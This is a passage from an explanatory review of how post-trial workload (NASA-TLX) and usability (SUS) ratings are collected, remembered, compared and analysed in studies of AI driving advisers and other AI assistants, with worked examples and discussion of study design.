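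The TLX scores did not differ significantly, but their order fits the interviews, in which people who heard both directions and reasons felt overwhelmed and those who saw the line on the track did not. However, people who heard only directions improved significantly despite having nearly the highest workload score. Their top speed also rose 9 mph less than that of people who had no explanation. That is bad in a race but could be good on a public road, so whether workload agrees with performance also depends on what counts as good performance.

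Across all four groups, 85% of participants agreed that the coach had improved their driving. Their lap times fell by almost 14 seconds on average, though some of that probably came from practice. Their confidence also rose, but neither confidence nor self-rated expertise predicted who moved closer to the racing line, the main skill the coach taught. Participants could tell they were going faster but were apparently poor judges of how well they had learned the racing line.

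Kaufman and colleagues also divided people into thirds by workload. Those in the middle third after watching improved their position more than those in the top third, which suggests that too much load makes it harder to learn. But the easiest lesson may not be the best, because those in the lowest third before watching improved less than those in the highest third. Both results need repeating, because each third had about 14 people and there were many comparisons.

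The researchers did not deliberately give drivers wrong advice in either driving experiment. Wang's experiment can show that drivers responded late to a correct warning, and the coaching experiment can show that they learned from correct instructions. Neither can show whether a popular assistant would lead drivers to make more mistakes when its advice was wrong.

### When good ratings and good results agree

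Workload ratings often rise as performance falls, particularly when the task gets harder. Oron-Gilad and colleagues asked 62 police officers to fill in the raw TLX after each of four shooting exercises at night. Average accuracy fell from 76% in a warm-up to 66% with a flashlight and 58% in an exercise that involved running between barrels, and workload tended to rise as the exercises became more complex. In a fourth exercise, with metal targets, workload rose but performance held steady. A model by Hancock and Warm, which Oron-Gilad's paper uses, predicts that rated workload rises before performance gets worse, so ratings can give an early warning.

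In a simulator study that Matthews and colleagues cite, Verwey and Veltman compared each driver across conditions and found that workload ratings also rose and fell with how often drivers moved the steering wheel. But drivers can steer more for many reasons, and steering more often is not necessarily less safe.

In another of Wang's experiments, with 24 people, drivers preferred conversational assistants and also drove better with them. In the ChatGPT study by Bond and colleagues (2025), which used a current kind of language model, drivers preferred the ChatGPT assistant to the scripted one and kept a steadier speed and lane position with it. These results count against any general rule that popular assistants are bad for driving. But steady driving does not show how people would treat a wrong recommendation from a fluent assistant. The assistant could help them by answering questions, or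 it could make the error more convincing.

The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that advice creates two kinds of work, which the TLX combines in one score. Drivers have to read or hear the advice, and they have to judge whether it is right. A clearer display reduces the first kind of work, so it should improve both ratings and driving. A system that discourages drivers from judging the advice also gets better ratings, but it makes them more likely to follow wrong advice.

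A system that drivers rate poorly can also do harm, because they may ignore its good advice if they dislike or distrust it. Half of the drivers in the speed-advice study expected to ignore some advice for that reason. Buçinca's 2021 paper cites evidence that people can resist unrequested advice when it contradicts what they already think. In the coaching experiment, participants who trusted the coach most moved closer to the racing line than those who trusted it least, although their trust may have grown because the lessons were working.

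In the invented example, drivers could resist some of B's advice and still make more good decisions than with A. They made 88 good decisions with B because they refused 16 of its 20 wrong recommendations and followed 72 of its 80 right ones. If irritation led them to follow fewer than 66 of the right ones, B would fall behind A's total of 82. Even then, B could be the safer choice if following wrong advice does much more harm than ignoring right advice.

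## What a rating given after the trial records

Drivers who fill in the TLX after a trial have to rate its easy and hard stretches together with one mark on each scale, and the instructions give no rule for combining them.

### Peak, average and accumulated load

Xie and Salvendy (2000), whom Babaei and colleagues quote, wrote that "nobody seems to know what mental workload is". *A methodology for modeling and predicting mental workload*, a Purdue University thesis, helps by distinguishing five things a person might be rating.

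The table applies them to two invented drives of 300 seconds each. In drive A, the load stays at 50 on a scale where 100 is the most the driver can cope with. In drive B, the load is 40 except for 30 seconds at 100, when the adviser recommends speeding up just as another car merges ahead.

| Kind of workload | Meaning | Drive A | Drive B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous | Load at one moment | 50 throughout | 40 or 100 |
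| Peak | Highest load at any moment | 50 | 100 |
| Accumulated | Load added up over every second | 15,000 | 13,800 |
| Average | Accumulated load ÷ 300 seconds | 50 | 46 |
| Overall | The driver's impression of the whole drive | Unknown | Unknown |

Drive B has the lower average, even though the driver reaches the limit only in B. B's average would pass A's only if the overload lasted more than 50 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 1.4 km in that time.

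A TLX score is a rating of overall workload, so its meaning depends on how people form one impression from the separate moments of a drive. The form doesn't specify how to do this. For temporal demand, people choose between a "slow and leisurely" pace and a "rapid and frantic" one, and drive B had periods of each.

Ballard and Stewart (2025), in *Comparing Post-Run and Retrospective Minute-by-Minute Workload Scores*, point out that nobody knows whether people who rate a long scenario report its peak workload or some kind of average. They set out to compare TLX scores for a whole flight-simulator run with ratings for each minute of it.

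### What people remember

In the chapter that introduced the TLX, Hart and Staveland warned that people form impressions of difficulty as they work but rarely put numbers on them or remember them. They wrote that "only the most recent information is directly accessible" for a verbal report, and that a later rating can draw only on what the person retained. They also expected people's preconceptions about the task to influence the rating.

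Research on emotion and pain suggests that people judge an experience afterwards largely by its most extreme moment and its final one, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. *From Experience to Memory* describes a 1993 experiment in which people moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt while they watched short film clips. Their feelings at those two moments best predicted the ratings they gave afterwards.

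*Mental effort and discomfort* (Hsu, Propp and colleagues, 2018) tested the rule on mental work. The 401 participants repeatedly added the last two numbers they had seen, for five to nine rounds of about a minute each. They rated their effort from 1 to 7 after every round. Three to six minutes after the task, they rated their total effort.

| Rating during the task | Correlation with effort remembered afterwards |
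|---|---|
| Average of all rounds | 0.77 |
| Highest round | 0.71 |
| Last round | 0.66 |
| First round | 0.58 |

The number of rounds had almost no correlation with remembered effort (−0.03), even though the question was about total effort. Hsu and colleagues conclude that people base their memories on the peak and the end instead of adding up the moments. But the average alone predicted remembered effort better than either the peak or the end, and adding both to the average raised the explained variance by only three percentage points.

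All these correlations are probably too high, because people who tend to give high ratings will do so both during the task and afterwards. Researchers can avoid this problem by varying when the hardest part comes. Peterson and Kozhokar (2017), in *Peak-End Effects for Subjective Mental Workload Ratings*, gave people the same three tasks in different orders. When the hardest task came last, people rated the session significantly higher on mental demand and effort. The overall TLX score also rose, but not significantly.

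Professionals show a similar pattern. In *The peak-end effects in controllers' mental workload evaluation*, 20 air traffic controllers worked through four simulated scenarios, which combined a high or low peak in workload with a high or low ending, and filled in the TLX after each. The peak had a significant effect on their ratings, and the ending had a marginal one. Some of the peak's effect may be accurate reporting, since a scenario with a higher peak can also contain more work.

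In the simplest version of the rule, people average the worst moment and the last one. Drive A would score 50. Drive B would score 70 if the bad 30 seconds came in the middle and 100 if they came at the end, although its average load is 46 either way. Real ratings would differ less, because average load also affects them. Researchers comparing two advisers should still make sure both trials end in the same kind of traffic.

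An easy ending can also make a task seem better than it was. Hsu and colleagues describe an experiment by Finn in which people learned a short list of difficult word pairs and a longer list with just as many difficult pairs, followed by some easier ones. The longer list took more work, but people remembered it as less difficult and preferred to repeat it. A poor speed adviser could similarly get a better rating if the traffic cleared just before the end of a trial.

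### Delay and carry-over

Delaying a rating seems to have little effect on group averages. Eggemeier, Crabtree and LaPointe (1983), in *The Effect of Delayed Report on Subjective Ratings of Mental Workload*, had 48 people do a memory task and rate it either immediately or later. They used the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique, in which people rate time load, mental effort and stress as low, medium or high. The delay did not significantly change the average, but many people's delayed ratings differed from their immediate ones, and these differences partly cancelled out.

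In *The Effect of Intervening Task Performance on Subjective Workload Ratings*, 30 people rated a similar task immediately, after a pause, or after doing more memory tasks at one of three levels of difficulty. Neither the pause nor the extra tasks significantly changed the average rating. But with five conditions, each probably had only about six people, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Errors that cancel out in a large group can still matter in a study of 16 drivers, and they matter more to a researcher who wants to know which drivers struggled.

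Earlier events can affect ratings more than the passing of time. In a simulator experiment in *Workload Transitions In Driving* (Morgan, 2008), 14 people drove with a navigation system that failed at certain points, and their workload ratings stayed high after the failures ended. *The Effect Of Prior Task Loading On Mental Workload*, a study of 32 drivers whose navigation system failed partway through, calls this kind of delayed recovery hysteresis.

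A navigation system gives driving advice, so the result is directly relevant to speed advisers. An adviser that goes wrong in the first minute could get a poor rating for a drive that was otherwise easy. That might be a fair rating of the adviser, but it would not show how demanding the other four minutes were.

Researchers agree less about whether one trial affects the ratings of the next. In a University of Dayton thesis on flight-simulator ratings, Fischer (1995) found that few researchers had studied the question and that their results contradicted one another.

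Hart and Staveland suspected that moving from easy tasks to hard ones, or the reverse, changes what raters mean by "low" and "high". They suggested showing people the range of difficulty before they rate anything. In a study of nine speed advisers, drivers could take two extra practice drives, one with an undemanding adviser and one with a demanding one.

### Dangerous moments and missing trials

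Good and bad advice can feel the same until something goes wrong, which usually doesn't happen in a five-minute trial. Suppose an adviser makes a dangerous recommendation once every ten hours of driving, on average. Someone who commutes for an hour a day would receive one about every two working weeks.

In the speed-advice study, each trial had 200 seconds of advice, so a driver would have about a 0.6% chance of receiving a dangerous recommendation. The chance that at least one of the 16 drivers would receive one is about 8.5%, so most likely all 16 ratings would come from people who had never seen the adviser's worst fault. If one driver did see it and gave a TLX score 40 points higher as a result, the group average would rise by only 2.5 points.

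Such a study is also weak evidence of safety, even if nothing dangerous happens during it. Sixteen trials add up to about 53 minutes with each adviser. When no dangerous moment occurs, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the time observed, so the true rate could be as high as one dangerous moment every 18 minutes.

In a simulator, researchers can script a danger, such as the car ahead braking hard just after the adviser recommends speeding up. An emergency in the last minute of the trial may influence the rating more than one in the middle. Surprise is also hard to repeat, because drivers who try several advisers in turn will be watching for the braking car by the third.

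Researchers can lose dangerous moments that did happen, too, if they keep ratings only from completed runs, as in the speed-advice study. An invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison:

| | Adviser C | Adviser D |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 20 |
| Crashes | 2 | 0 |
| Average TLX, completed runs | 40 | 43 |
| TLX that drivers would give after a crash | 90 | None |
| Average TLX, all attempts | 45 | 43 |

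Adviser C looks less demanding only because the study omits its two worst drives.

Exclusions that researchers make for good reasons can have the same effect. Hsu and colleagues left out 10 people who failed the practice rounds and 8 whose accuracy was extreme. *Synthetic TLX* excluded 26 of 188 online submissions for lack of genuine effort. The signs included buying the wrong items and answering too many questions incorrectly, which people who find the task too hard also do.

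It is better to collect a rating after every run, including those that end in a crash, and to report the average rating with and without the failed runs. A rating given after a crash partly reflects the shock, so the two averages measure different things.

### Expecting help from AI

People have expectations before a trial as well as memories after it. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) tested whether the word "AI" alone changes how people rate a device. In the study, 28 students used an ordinary computer mouse to click on targets of different sizes and distances.

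Each student did this three times. The researchers described the mouse once as ordinary, once as having AI that predicted and corrected its movements, and once as having AI that used readings from a sensor under the student's other hand to adjust the cursor. The software connection and the sensor readings were fake, and the mouse worked the same way each time.

| | Ordinary | "Predictive AI" | "AI with sensor" |
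|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance, 1 to 7 | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Raw TLX | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| SUS | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Wrong clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Speed and accuracy combined, bits per second | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |

Expectations rose by about two points on a seven-point scale, but workload ratings, errors and speed did not change significantly. The 10-point drop in the SUS score is harder to interpret. It was significant in an analysis of variance (p = 0.02), but the scores were not normally distributed, and a test that doesn't require this gave p = 0.10. Students also had to rest a hand on the fake sensor, which could have made the mouse more awkward to use regardless of their expectations.

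The researchers chose a sample of 28 people to detect medium-sized effects, so the experiment could have missed a small one. The average TLX scores did fall slightly with each AI label.

In interviews, most students said they had noticed the AI helping them, and many described the "predictive" mouse as smoother or faster. No one suspected a deception, although some wondered whether they had just improved with practice. These accounts contradicted the questionnaires, which were right in this case. The drivers in the speed-advice study did not know which adviser they had, so labels can't explain why they preferred some advisers in interviews. But researchers who tell drivers which version is more intelligent should be wary of what drivers then say about it.

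Earlier placebo experiments, which von Felten and colleagues review, had mixed results:

- Kosch and colleagues told people that an AI system was adapting a task to them. People rated their own performance higher both before and after the task, but their actual performance did not change.
- In another experiment, people reacted faster when they believed that AI was helping them.
- Players of a video game reported more immersion when they heard that it used AI.
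- Leffrang and Mueller found that calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed what people thought of it but not whether they took its advice.

In the studies of productivity tasks that used the TLX and the SUS, a false AI label changed neither score. So far, such labels have reliably raised people's expectations and sometimes their reports of their own success, but have had little effect on either questionnaire's scores.

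These results may not carry over to driving. People who click on a target see at once whether they hit it, which can correct a false expectation within seconds. Drivers get much less feedback on whether advice is working, so the label could have more influence on their ratings. Researchers could test this by giving drivers the same speed adviser twice, labelled once as an AI system and once as a fixed timetable.

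### Forecasting ratings without people

If TLX scores reflected only common beliefs about which tasks are hard, someone who had never done a task could predict its score from a description. *Synthetic TLX* describes a similar test, in which AI agents forecast people's workload ratings before anyone does the task.

The researchers first recruited 162 people online. Each person wrote emails, shopped on a website or questioned a chatbot to solve a mystery. Everyone did three versions of their task, one plain, one more complex, and one needlessly awkward, with clutter, repetition or badly placed information. They filled in the raw TLX after each version.

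Agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then forecast the scores under four sets of instructions. The researchers told some agents to estimate the workload as an AI and others to imagine being human. Some agents only read the task materials, while others wrote the email, clicked through the website or talked to the chatbot. The forecasts came closest to the human ratings when agents imagined being human and did the task. The table compares those forecasts with the human averages, converted here to a scale from 0 to 100.

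| Task | Rater | Plain | More complex | Awkward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| Email | Agents | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Website | People | 20 | 26 | 33 |
| Website | Agents | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| Chatbot | People | 46 | 57 | 52 |
| Chatbot | Agents | 17 | 23 | 22 |

The agents correctly forecast that both of the harder versions would score above the plain one in every task, but they greatly underestimated the workload of the email and chatbot tasks. For the website task, people found the awkward version most demanding, while the agents predicted it would be the complex one. The agents also ordered the two harder versions of the email task differently from people, but the difference between people's scores for those versions was too small to be significant.

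The best correlation between forecasts and human averages was 0.834, for the chatbot task. It is less impressive than it looks because the researchers calculated it over all six subscales at once, so an agent could get part of the pattern right just by rating typing low on physical effort. A designer who wants to know which of two advisers is less tiring needs the agents to rank whole versions correctly, and they made mistakes in those rankings. The researchers also showed that a simple conversion formula brings the forecasts closer to the human scale, but they seem to have checked the formula on the same scores they used to fit it.

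The researchers repeated the email task with Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 and found the same reversed order, so the mistake is not limited to one model.

If an agent forecast people's ratings perfectly, the ratings might reflect real features of the task, such as the number of steps, which the agent can also detect. Or people might be repeating shared ideas about what counts as hard work, which the agent could have learned from text, including decades of published TLX studies. Good forecasts alone can't show which explanation is right.

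Other evidence supports the first explanation, at least partly. The false AI labels did not detectably change the TLX scores for the mouse, as they should have if ratings only reflected beliefs. The agents also forecast better when they did the task than when they only read about it, so doing the task seems to provide information that a description lacks.

The agents did not mention that item names on the awkward website appeared only when the pointer hovered over a picture, which may be one reason they underestimated its workload. Human ratings of speed advice may be useful mainly because they reflect problems a forecast misses, such as a recommendation that arrives just as the driver is checking a mirror. No one in the experiment drove a car or had to respond within seconds, so the accuracy of such forecasts for driving is unknown.

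### Ratings closer to the event

Researchers who want to know about particular moments can ask for ratings nearer to them. Each way of doing this has a cost.

| Method | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings at fixed times during the drive | Shows how load rises and falls | Adds a task, and busy drivers may skip it |
| Pausing the simulator | Gives time for all six TLX ratings | Interrupts the drive and gives the driver a rest |
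| Replaying video afterwards | Leaves the drive undisturbed | Lengthens the session, and drivers already know how each event ended |
| Rating each event | Links a score to one recommendation | Covers only the events that researchers choose |

The oldest of these remedies is to collect ratings at fixed times. In *Subjective Pilot Workload Assessment*, Rehmann, Stein and Rosenberg (1983) had pilots and non-pilots rate their workload every minute during a tracking task, which relied less on memory than a questionnaire after the flight. Drivers can't mark the TLX lines that often, but Hart and Staveland suggested that people doing a real task could say numbers from 0 to 20 instead.

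Even a rating every minute can understate a short overload. If the bad 30 seconds of drive B fell within a single minute, the average load for that minute would be 70. If they were split equally between two minutes, each would average 55, close to drive A's steady 50. Asking for spoken ratings can also slow drivers' reactions, since drivers in the Tesla study reacted more slowly while they were talking. Overloaded drivers are the most likely to ignore a request for a rating, so researchers should count a missing answer as a possible sign of overload.

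Pausing the simulator avoids the extra load but can change the rest of the drive. If a pause comes straight after a bad recommendation, the driver can infer that something important has just happened and may then trust the adviser less. Researchers can hide the purpose of these pauses by also pausing at uneventful moments, though this makes the session longer.

In the speed-advice study, nine five-minute drives take 45 minutes. Replaying them all in full on video would take another 45, leaving no time in the 90-minute session to fill in forms. Showing two 30-second clips from each drive would take nine minutes, but drivers who see a clip of a near miss know that it ended safely and may rate the near miss as easier than it felt.

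For *Comparison of In-Flight and Post-Flight Use of NASA-TLX*, Mansikka, Virtanen and Harris had 21 people fly two simulated missions, each with an instrument landing approach followed by a steady climbing turn. In one mission, people rated the approach while still in the air. A driving researcher could likewise script a wrong recommendation, follow it with a quiet stretch of road, and have the driver rate the event aloud with one number during that stretch. Two such events per drive would add only a few seconds of talking, and the driver could still fill in the TLX and the SUS at the end.

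## Whether scores can be compared between designs and studies

A rating needs something to compare it with, even if the driver gives it at the right moment. Researchers can compare it with the same driver's rating of another adviser or with published scores. Using published scores saves extra testing, but the comparison is valid only if both scores come from the same questions, asked in the same way about similar work.

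### Reference values for the TLX

Researchers have collected published TLX scores so that others can judge whether a new one is high. *A Meta-Analysis of NASA-TLX Global Workload Scores* (Grier, 2016) covers 1,173 scores, which ranged from 6.21 to 88.5. Morten Hertzum reviewed 556 papers and found a mean of 42. If drivers rated their workload with an AI adviser at 35, the score would be below that mean.

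The collections contain the tasks that researchers chose to study, so a designer cannot take their average as a normal or safe amount of work. They probably also mix raw and weighted scores, because most papers at CHI do not state which formula produced their scores.

The average workload score also depends heavily on the job. In *How Demanding Is Healthcare Work?*, Hertzum reviewed 87 healthcare studies, 37 in real-life settings and 50 in laboratories without real patients. In real-life settings, nurses averaged 63 and physicians 40. This 23-point gap is larger than most gaps between two versions of an adviser. Hertzum warns against applying laboratory scores to real work, which matters for driving because most studies of advice use simulators.

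Some researchers use published scores as cut-offs. *From construction machines to remote construction robots* compares the TLX score for operating a remote-controlled crane with a value of about 18 for everyday activities such as having a conversation, and counts any score above 50 as high. Hart called such a cut-off a "redline" and thought researchers were still a long way from finding one that holds across tasks. By the crane paper's rule, the average nurse in Hertzum's review has a high workload. That may well be true, but the rule does not link a score of 50 to the point where people start making mistakes.

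Hart and Staveland thought that comparing absolute ratings across different kinds of task was generally not meaningful. One reason is that people adjust how they use the scale to suit the tasks they are given, so the hardest drive in an easy experiment may get the same rating as a moderate drive in a hard one.

TLX scores vary a lot even for a single standard task. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* compares scores from 19 articles that used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer test in which people do several pilot-like jobs at once, such as tracking a target and watching gauges.

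| | Average TLX | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Easy version | 25.3 | 10 to 56 |
| Hard version | 62.8 | 45 to 77 |
| Gap between the versions | 37 | 20 to 70 |

A score of 50 could come from either the easy or the hard version of the task, so someone comparing the easy version in one article with the hard version in another could rank them in the wrong order. But when the same researchers tested both, the hard version always scored at least 20 points higher.

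Much of the variation between laboratories also came from real differences in the test. Each laboratory chose how often events happened, and the event rate explained 74% of the variation in scores for the hard version but only 23% for the easy one. This suggests a middle position between the collectors of reference values and Hart and Staveland. Scores from different studies can be worth comparing if the task is the same and the papers describe its settings, but speed advisers don't have a standard task yet.

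### Reference values for the SUS

The SUS has better reference values, because researchers have changed it less and have always scored it from 0 to 100. The most commonly quoted average is 68. Bangor, Kortum and Miller (2009), in *Determining What Individual SUS Scores Mean*, report an average of 69.5 over 3,463 questionnaires from 273 studies. Half of the studies had an average between 62.6 and 77.8.

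To find out what SUS scores meant to users, Bangor and colleagues added an eleventh question to 964 questionnaires. It asked people to choose one of seven labels for how user-friendly the product was, and 959 people answered it properly. The table gives the average SUS score for each label and the range within one standard deviation of that average, cut off at 0 and 100.

| Label | Average SUS | Band around the average | People who chose it |
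|---|---|---|---|
| Best imaginable | 90.9 | 78 to 100 | 16 |
| Excellent | 85.5 | 75 to 96 | 289 |
| Good | 71.4 | 60 to 83 | 345 |
| OK | 50.9 | 37 to 65 | 211 |
| Poor | 35.7 | 23 to 48 | 72 |
| Awful | 20.3 | 9 to 32 | 22 |
| Worst imaginable | 12.5 | 0 to 26 | 4 |

The labels at the two ends are based on data from very few people. Some project teams took "OK" to mean that a product needed no more work, although products with such scores had clear faults, so Bangor and colleagues decided to replace it with a word such as "fair". They also noticed that some people gave a favourable SUS score after failing to complete the test tasks.

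Letter grades are even less settled. Bangor and colleagues suggested the usual American school grades, in which 90 or more is an A and 70 barely passes. MeasuringU, a usability research firm, grades on a curve instead, so the same score can get a different letter under each system. A score's rank also depends on the collection it is compared with. MeasuringU puts a score of 52 at the 15th percentile of its database, but fewer than 5% of the studies Bangor and colleagues collected had an average below 50.

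These tables don't work well for single drivers or small groups. About 18% of individual questionnaires scored below 50, but a far smaller share of studies averaged below 50, so a researcher should not use study averages to rank one person. If 16 drivers gave an adviser an average SUS of 70 with a standard deviation of 15, the 95% confidence interval would run from 62 to 78, which covers the middle half of the 273 studies. Clark and colleagues likewise warn that the intervals from small samples are often too wide to match a score to a label.

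The SUS averages come from questionnaires about websites (41% of the questionnaires), mobile phones, automated telephone menus, desktop programs, hardware and television services, but not cars. Averages differed by product, from 65.9 for mobile phones to 76.2 for desktop programs. People using these products could generally stop and reread a screen, whereas a driver has to keep up with the traffic.

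A reference value built on ordinary software is therefore most useful for identifying advisers that are hard to use. If drivers gave an adviser an average of 45, something about it would probably confuse people in any setting. An average of 70 means only that drivers found the adviser about as easy to use as people find a typical website. The speed advisers with the longest hold reached that level, although their drivers were lukewarm about using them.

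### How recent studies of AI advice use the forms

Recent studies of AI advice change the questionnaires or the procedure in so many ways that few of their scores are comparable with the published averages.

In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues, 2026), seven people monitored a simulated drone on a disaster-response mission, with and without an AI assistant that interpreted the mission and guided them. They rated only three of the six TLX subscales (mental demand, effort and frustration), on a scale from 1 to 5. The three ratings average 2.53 without the assistant and 1.57 with it. If the scale is converted so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 100, these averages are 38 and 14.

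Even the converted numbers are not TLX scores, because Saha and colleagues left out physical demand and time pressure. Their reason was sensible, since neither changed between the two conditions. But people at a desk usually rate physical demand low, so including it would probably have lowered both averages.

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH*, tested software that recommends a route and a speed to people who drive a small off-road vehicle by remote control. They asked 15 operators how much workload they expected without recommendations, then asked again after they had reviewed the recommendations. The average TLX score was 34.7 the first time and 22.2 the second.

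These scores are forecasts, whereas researchers normally give people the TLX after a task, as *Synthetic TLX* points out. Every operator also answered in the same order. The second score might be lower because the recommendations would help, because the operators had become more familiar with the question, or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Meng and colleagues rightly call the result descriptive and do not treat it as evidence that the recommendations reduced workload.

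The convoy study, *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives* (Stevenson, 2025), was much larger, with 240 people in 40 teams of six. Each team had three drivers and three lookouts in three simulated cars, and everyone searched for targets. The teams did four 16-minute drives in random order: one with no help, one with cars that drove themselves, one with an AI system that alerted one lookout to targets, and one with both.

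The drivers' average workload fell from about 41 with no help to 31 when the cars drove themselves. The lookouts' average stayed at about 48 in both conditions, and the AI alerts hardly changed their ratings either. Only one of the three lookouts in each team received the alerts, so an average over all three could fail to show a benefit to that person.

Stevenson used a newer version of the TLX, which replaces the questions about frustration and performance with ones about emotional demand and the demand of monitoring one's own performance. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, had made the same replacements because they thought the new questions reflected workload better. When the cars drove themselves, the drivers' ratings on the new question about monitoring their performance fell by almost 20 points, which accounts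 for about a third of the drop in their total.

Piersigilli and Caruso (2026), in *Proactive Artificial Intelligence*, studied when an automated car should speak to its passenger. In virtual reality, 28 students rode through a sightseeing trip while an AI system made suggestions before, during or after an event such as passing an attraction. The average workload was 3.97 for suggestions before the event, 4.17 during it and 3.54 after it. These cannot be scores out of 100, and readers have to look in the supplementary files for the scale. If it ran from 1 to 7, the scores would be about 50, 53 and 42 out of 100. Students reported the lowest workload with the late suggestions, but they also trusted them least and found them least useful.

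Percentage changes in scores are also hard to compare, because their size depends on where the scale starts. In *RecalibrateGPT* (Wani, 2026), 12 people looked at pairs of chatbot screens side by side and rated both on a 7-point TLX. The averages were 5.4 for the standard chatbot and 2.7 for the new design, which Wani describes as cutting workload by half. But the scale starts at 1, so the scores convert to 73 and 28 out of 100, a fall of 61%. Researchers should therefore report the difference in points. Wani also collected SUS ratings only for the new design, so its label of "excellent" is based only on comparison with published averages.

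### Changes that break the comparison

Some of these changes are easy to undo with arithmetic, and others cannot be undone at all.

| Change | Example | Can readers compare the score with published ones? |
|---|---|---|
| A different number of points on the scale | Piersigilli and Caruso | Yes, once they know both ends of the scale |
| Weighting the ratings | Pahr and Di Bartolomeo | Yes, if the paper also gives the raw ratings |
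| Leaving out subscales | Saha and colleagues | Only one subscale at a time |
| Replacing questions | Stevenson | Only on the questions that stayed the same |
| Translating the form | 28 articles in Hart's survey | Only after someone has tested the translation |
| Asking about expected workload | Meng and colleagues | No |
| Rating screens without doing the task | Wani | No |

Small details of the scale also affect whether scores can be compared. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 people designed criteria for judging whether an AI system is fair, then rated the work on a TLX scale that the paper describes as running from 0 to 21. The paper lists every answer, and none is below 1, so the scale may have started at 1. The average of 7.00 would be 33 out of 100 if the scale started at 0, and 30 if it started at 1. *Design Matters* (2025) warns that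 researchers have no standard for how the scale looks or how they round the marks, and that these differences may bias the results.

*Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a study of robot help for people with dementia, did better by printing its questions and conversion formula. People answered from 1 to 10, and the formula converts the average to a scale of 0 to 100 by subtracting 1, dividing by 9 and multiplying by 100. But one question asks how successful people were, with 10 as the high end, and the printed method has no step that reverses the answer. Without that step, doing well would raise the workload score.

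Hart thought people could adapt the form to a particular job if they tested the new version first. In that 2006 survey, researchers had deleted subscales in 12 articles and added some in 6, often while still calling the result the NASA-TLX. Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, ran the kind of test Hart wanted, using ratings from 716 simulated missions to examine whether fighter pilots' scores would stay valid with fewer subscales.

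### Repeated ratings from the same drivers

Comparing advisers within one study avoids most of these problems, but the analysis has to account for repeated ratings from the same few people. The 716 missions, for example, came from only 20 pilots.

Suppose that 16 drivers each rate three versions of an adviser, for 48 ratings in all. A repeated-measures analysis of variance divides up the degrees of freedom like this:

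| Source of differences | Calculation | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 3 − 1 | 2 |
| Drivers' usual levels | 16 − 1 | 15 |
| Drivers disagreeing about the versions | 15 × 2 | 30 |
| Total | 48 − 1 | 47 |

The 30 degrees of freedom belong to the error term, which is used to judge whether the versions differ. The error term would be small, and the difference convincing, if every driver rated version B about 10 points above version A, but it would be large if half the drivers preferred A and half preferred B.

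The speed-advice study had 144 ratings because each of its 16 drivers tried three hold lengths of each policy type. A comparison of the three policy types still has 30 degrees of freedom, because three ratings of the same policy type from one driver partly repeat that driver's opinion of it. It would have 144 − 3 = 141 if the ratings had come from 144 different people.

The significance threshold changes modestly. At the 0.05 level, F must exceed 3.32 with 30 degrees of freedom and 3.06 with 141. The error term is the bigger concern, because using the wrong one can make a difference look much more or less certain than it is. Readers can quickly check the degrees of freedom. Piersigilli and Caruso had 28 people and three conditions, so the degrees of freedom should be 27 × 2 = 54, which is what they report.

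### The order of the drives

Drivers get better with practice, then tired or bored, so if one adviser always came last, practice would improve its scores and boredom would worsen them. Researchers therefore vary the order in which drivers try the advisers.

Piersigilli and Caruso used a Latin square, in which each condition appears once in each position. One group received suggestions before the event in the first condition, during it in the second and after it in the third. Another group's order was during, after, before, and the last group's was after, before, during. This cancels out the effects of practice and tiredness if they build steadily and the groups are equal in size. Twenty-eight people cannot be split equally into three groups, but the imbalance is small.

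The design does not cancel out the effect of one condition on the next. In these three orders, "during" follows "before" twice but never follows "after". If an early suggestion makes the next one seem intrusive, "during" will be rated worse than it otherwise would be. Using all six orders solves this, because every condition then follows every other equally often. For three advisers, 18 drivers would be better than 16, because 18 divides evenly among the six orders. Nine advisers would need 18 carefully chosen orders for the same balance.

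Random orders, as in the convoy study, even out on average but can be lopsided by chance in a small group.

### Mixed models

A mixed model handles the order of the drives and the differences between people in one calculation. It treats each rating as a sum:

Rating = average for the version + this driver's usual level + effect of the drive's position + whatever is left over

A random intercept represents each driver's usual score, which keeps drivers who give everything high or low marks from distorting the comparison. Researchers can also add a random slope to allow for an adviser helping some drivers more than others. If each driver rates the same version several times, a model without this slope will usually understate the uncertainty in the difference between versions.

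Mixed models can also be used when some drives are missing. In the convoy study, one person completed only two of the four drives, and the model could still include the ratings from those two. A traditional repeated-measures analysis would normally exclude that person entirely.

Stevenson's model accounted for each person's usual rating and the order of the drives, but the paper doesn't describe a term for the team. The six people in a convoy share a drive, so a chaotic run could raise all six ratings together. The 40 teams provided enough data to include each team's usual rating in the model, and without it the published p-values may be too small.

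### Small samples and designs that look equal

A study's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With 16 drivers who each try both versions, a study has 80% power only for differences of at least 0.75 standard deviations. This is the standard deviation of the differences between each driver's two scores. If it is 15 SUS points, the smallest gap the study can reliably detect is about 11 points. If the study compares three versions in pairs and corrects for making three tests, the smallest gap rises to about 0.9 standard deviations, or 13 to 14 points.

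Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. With 16 drivers, an observed difference is significant only if it is at least 0.53 standard deviations. If the true difference is 0.3, any significant result in the right direction overstates it by more than three quarters.

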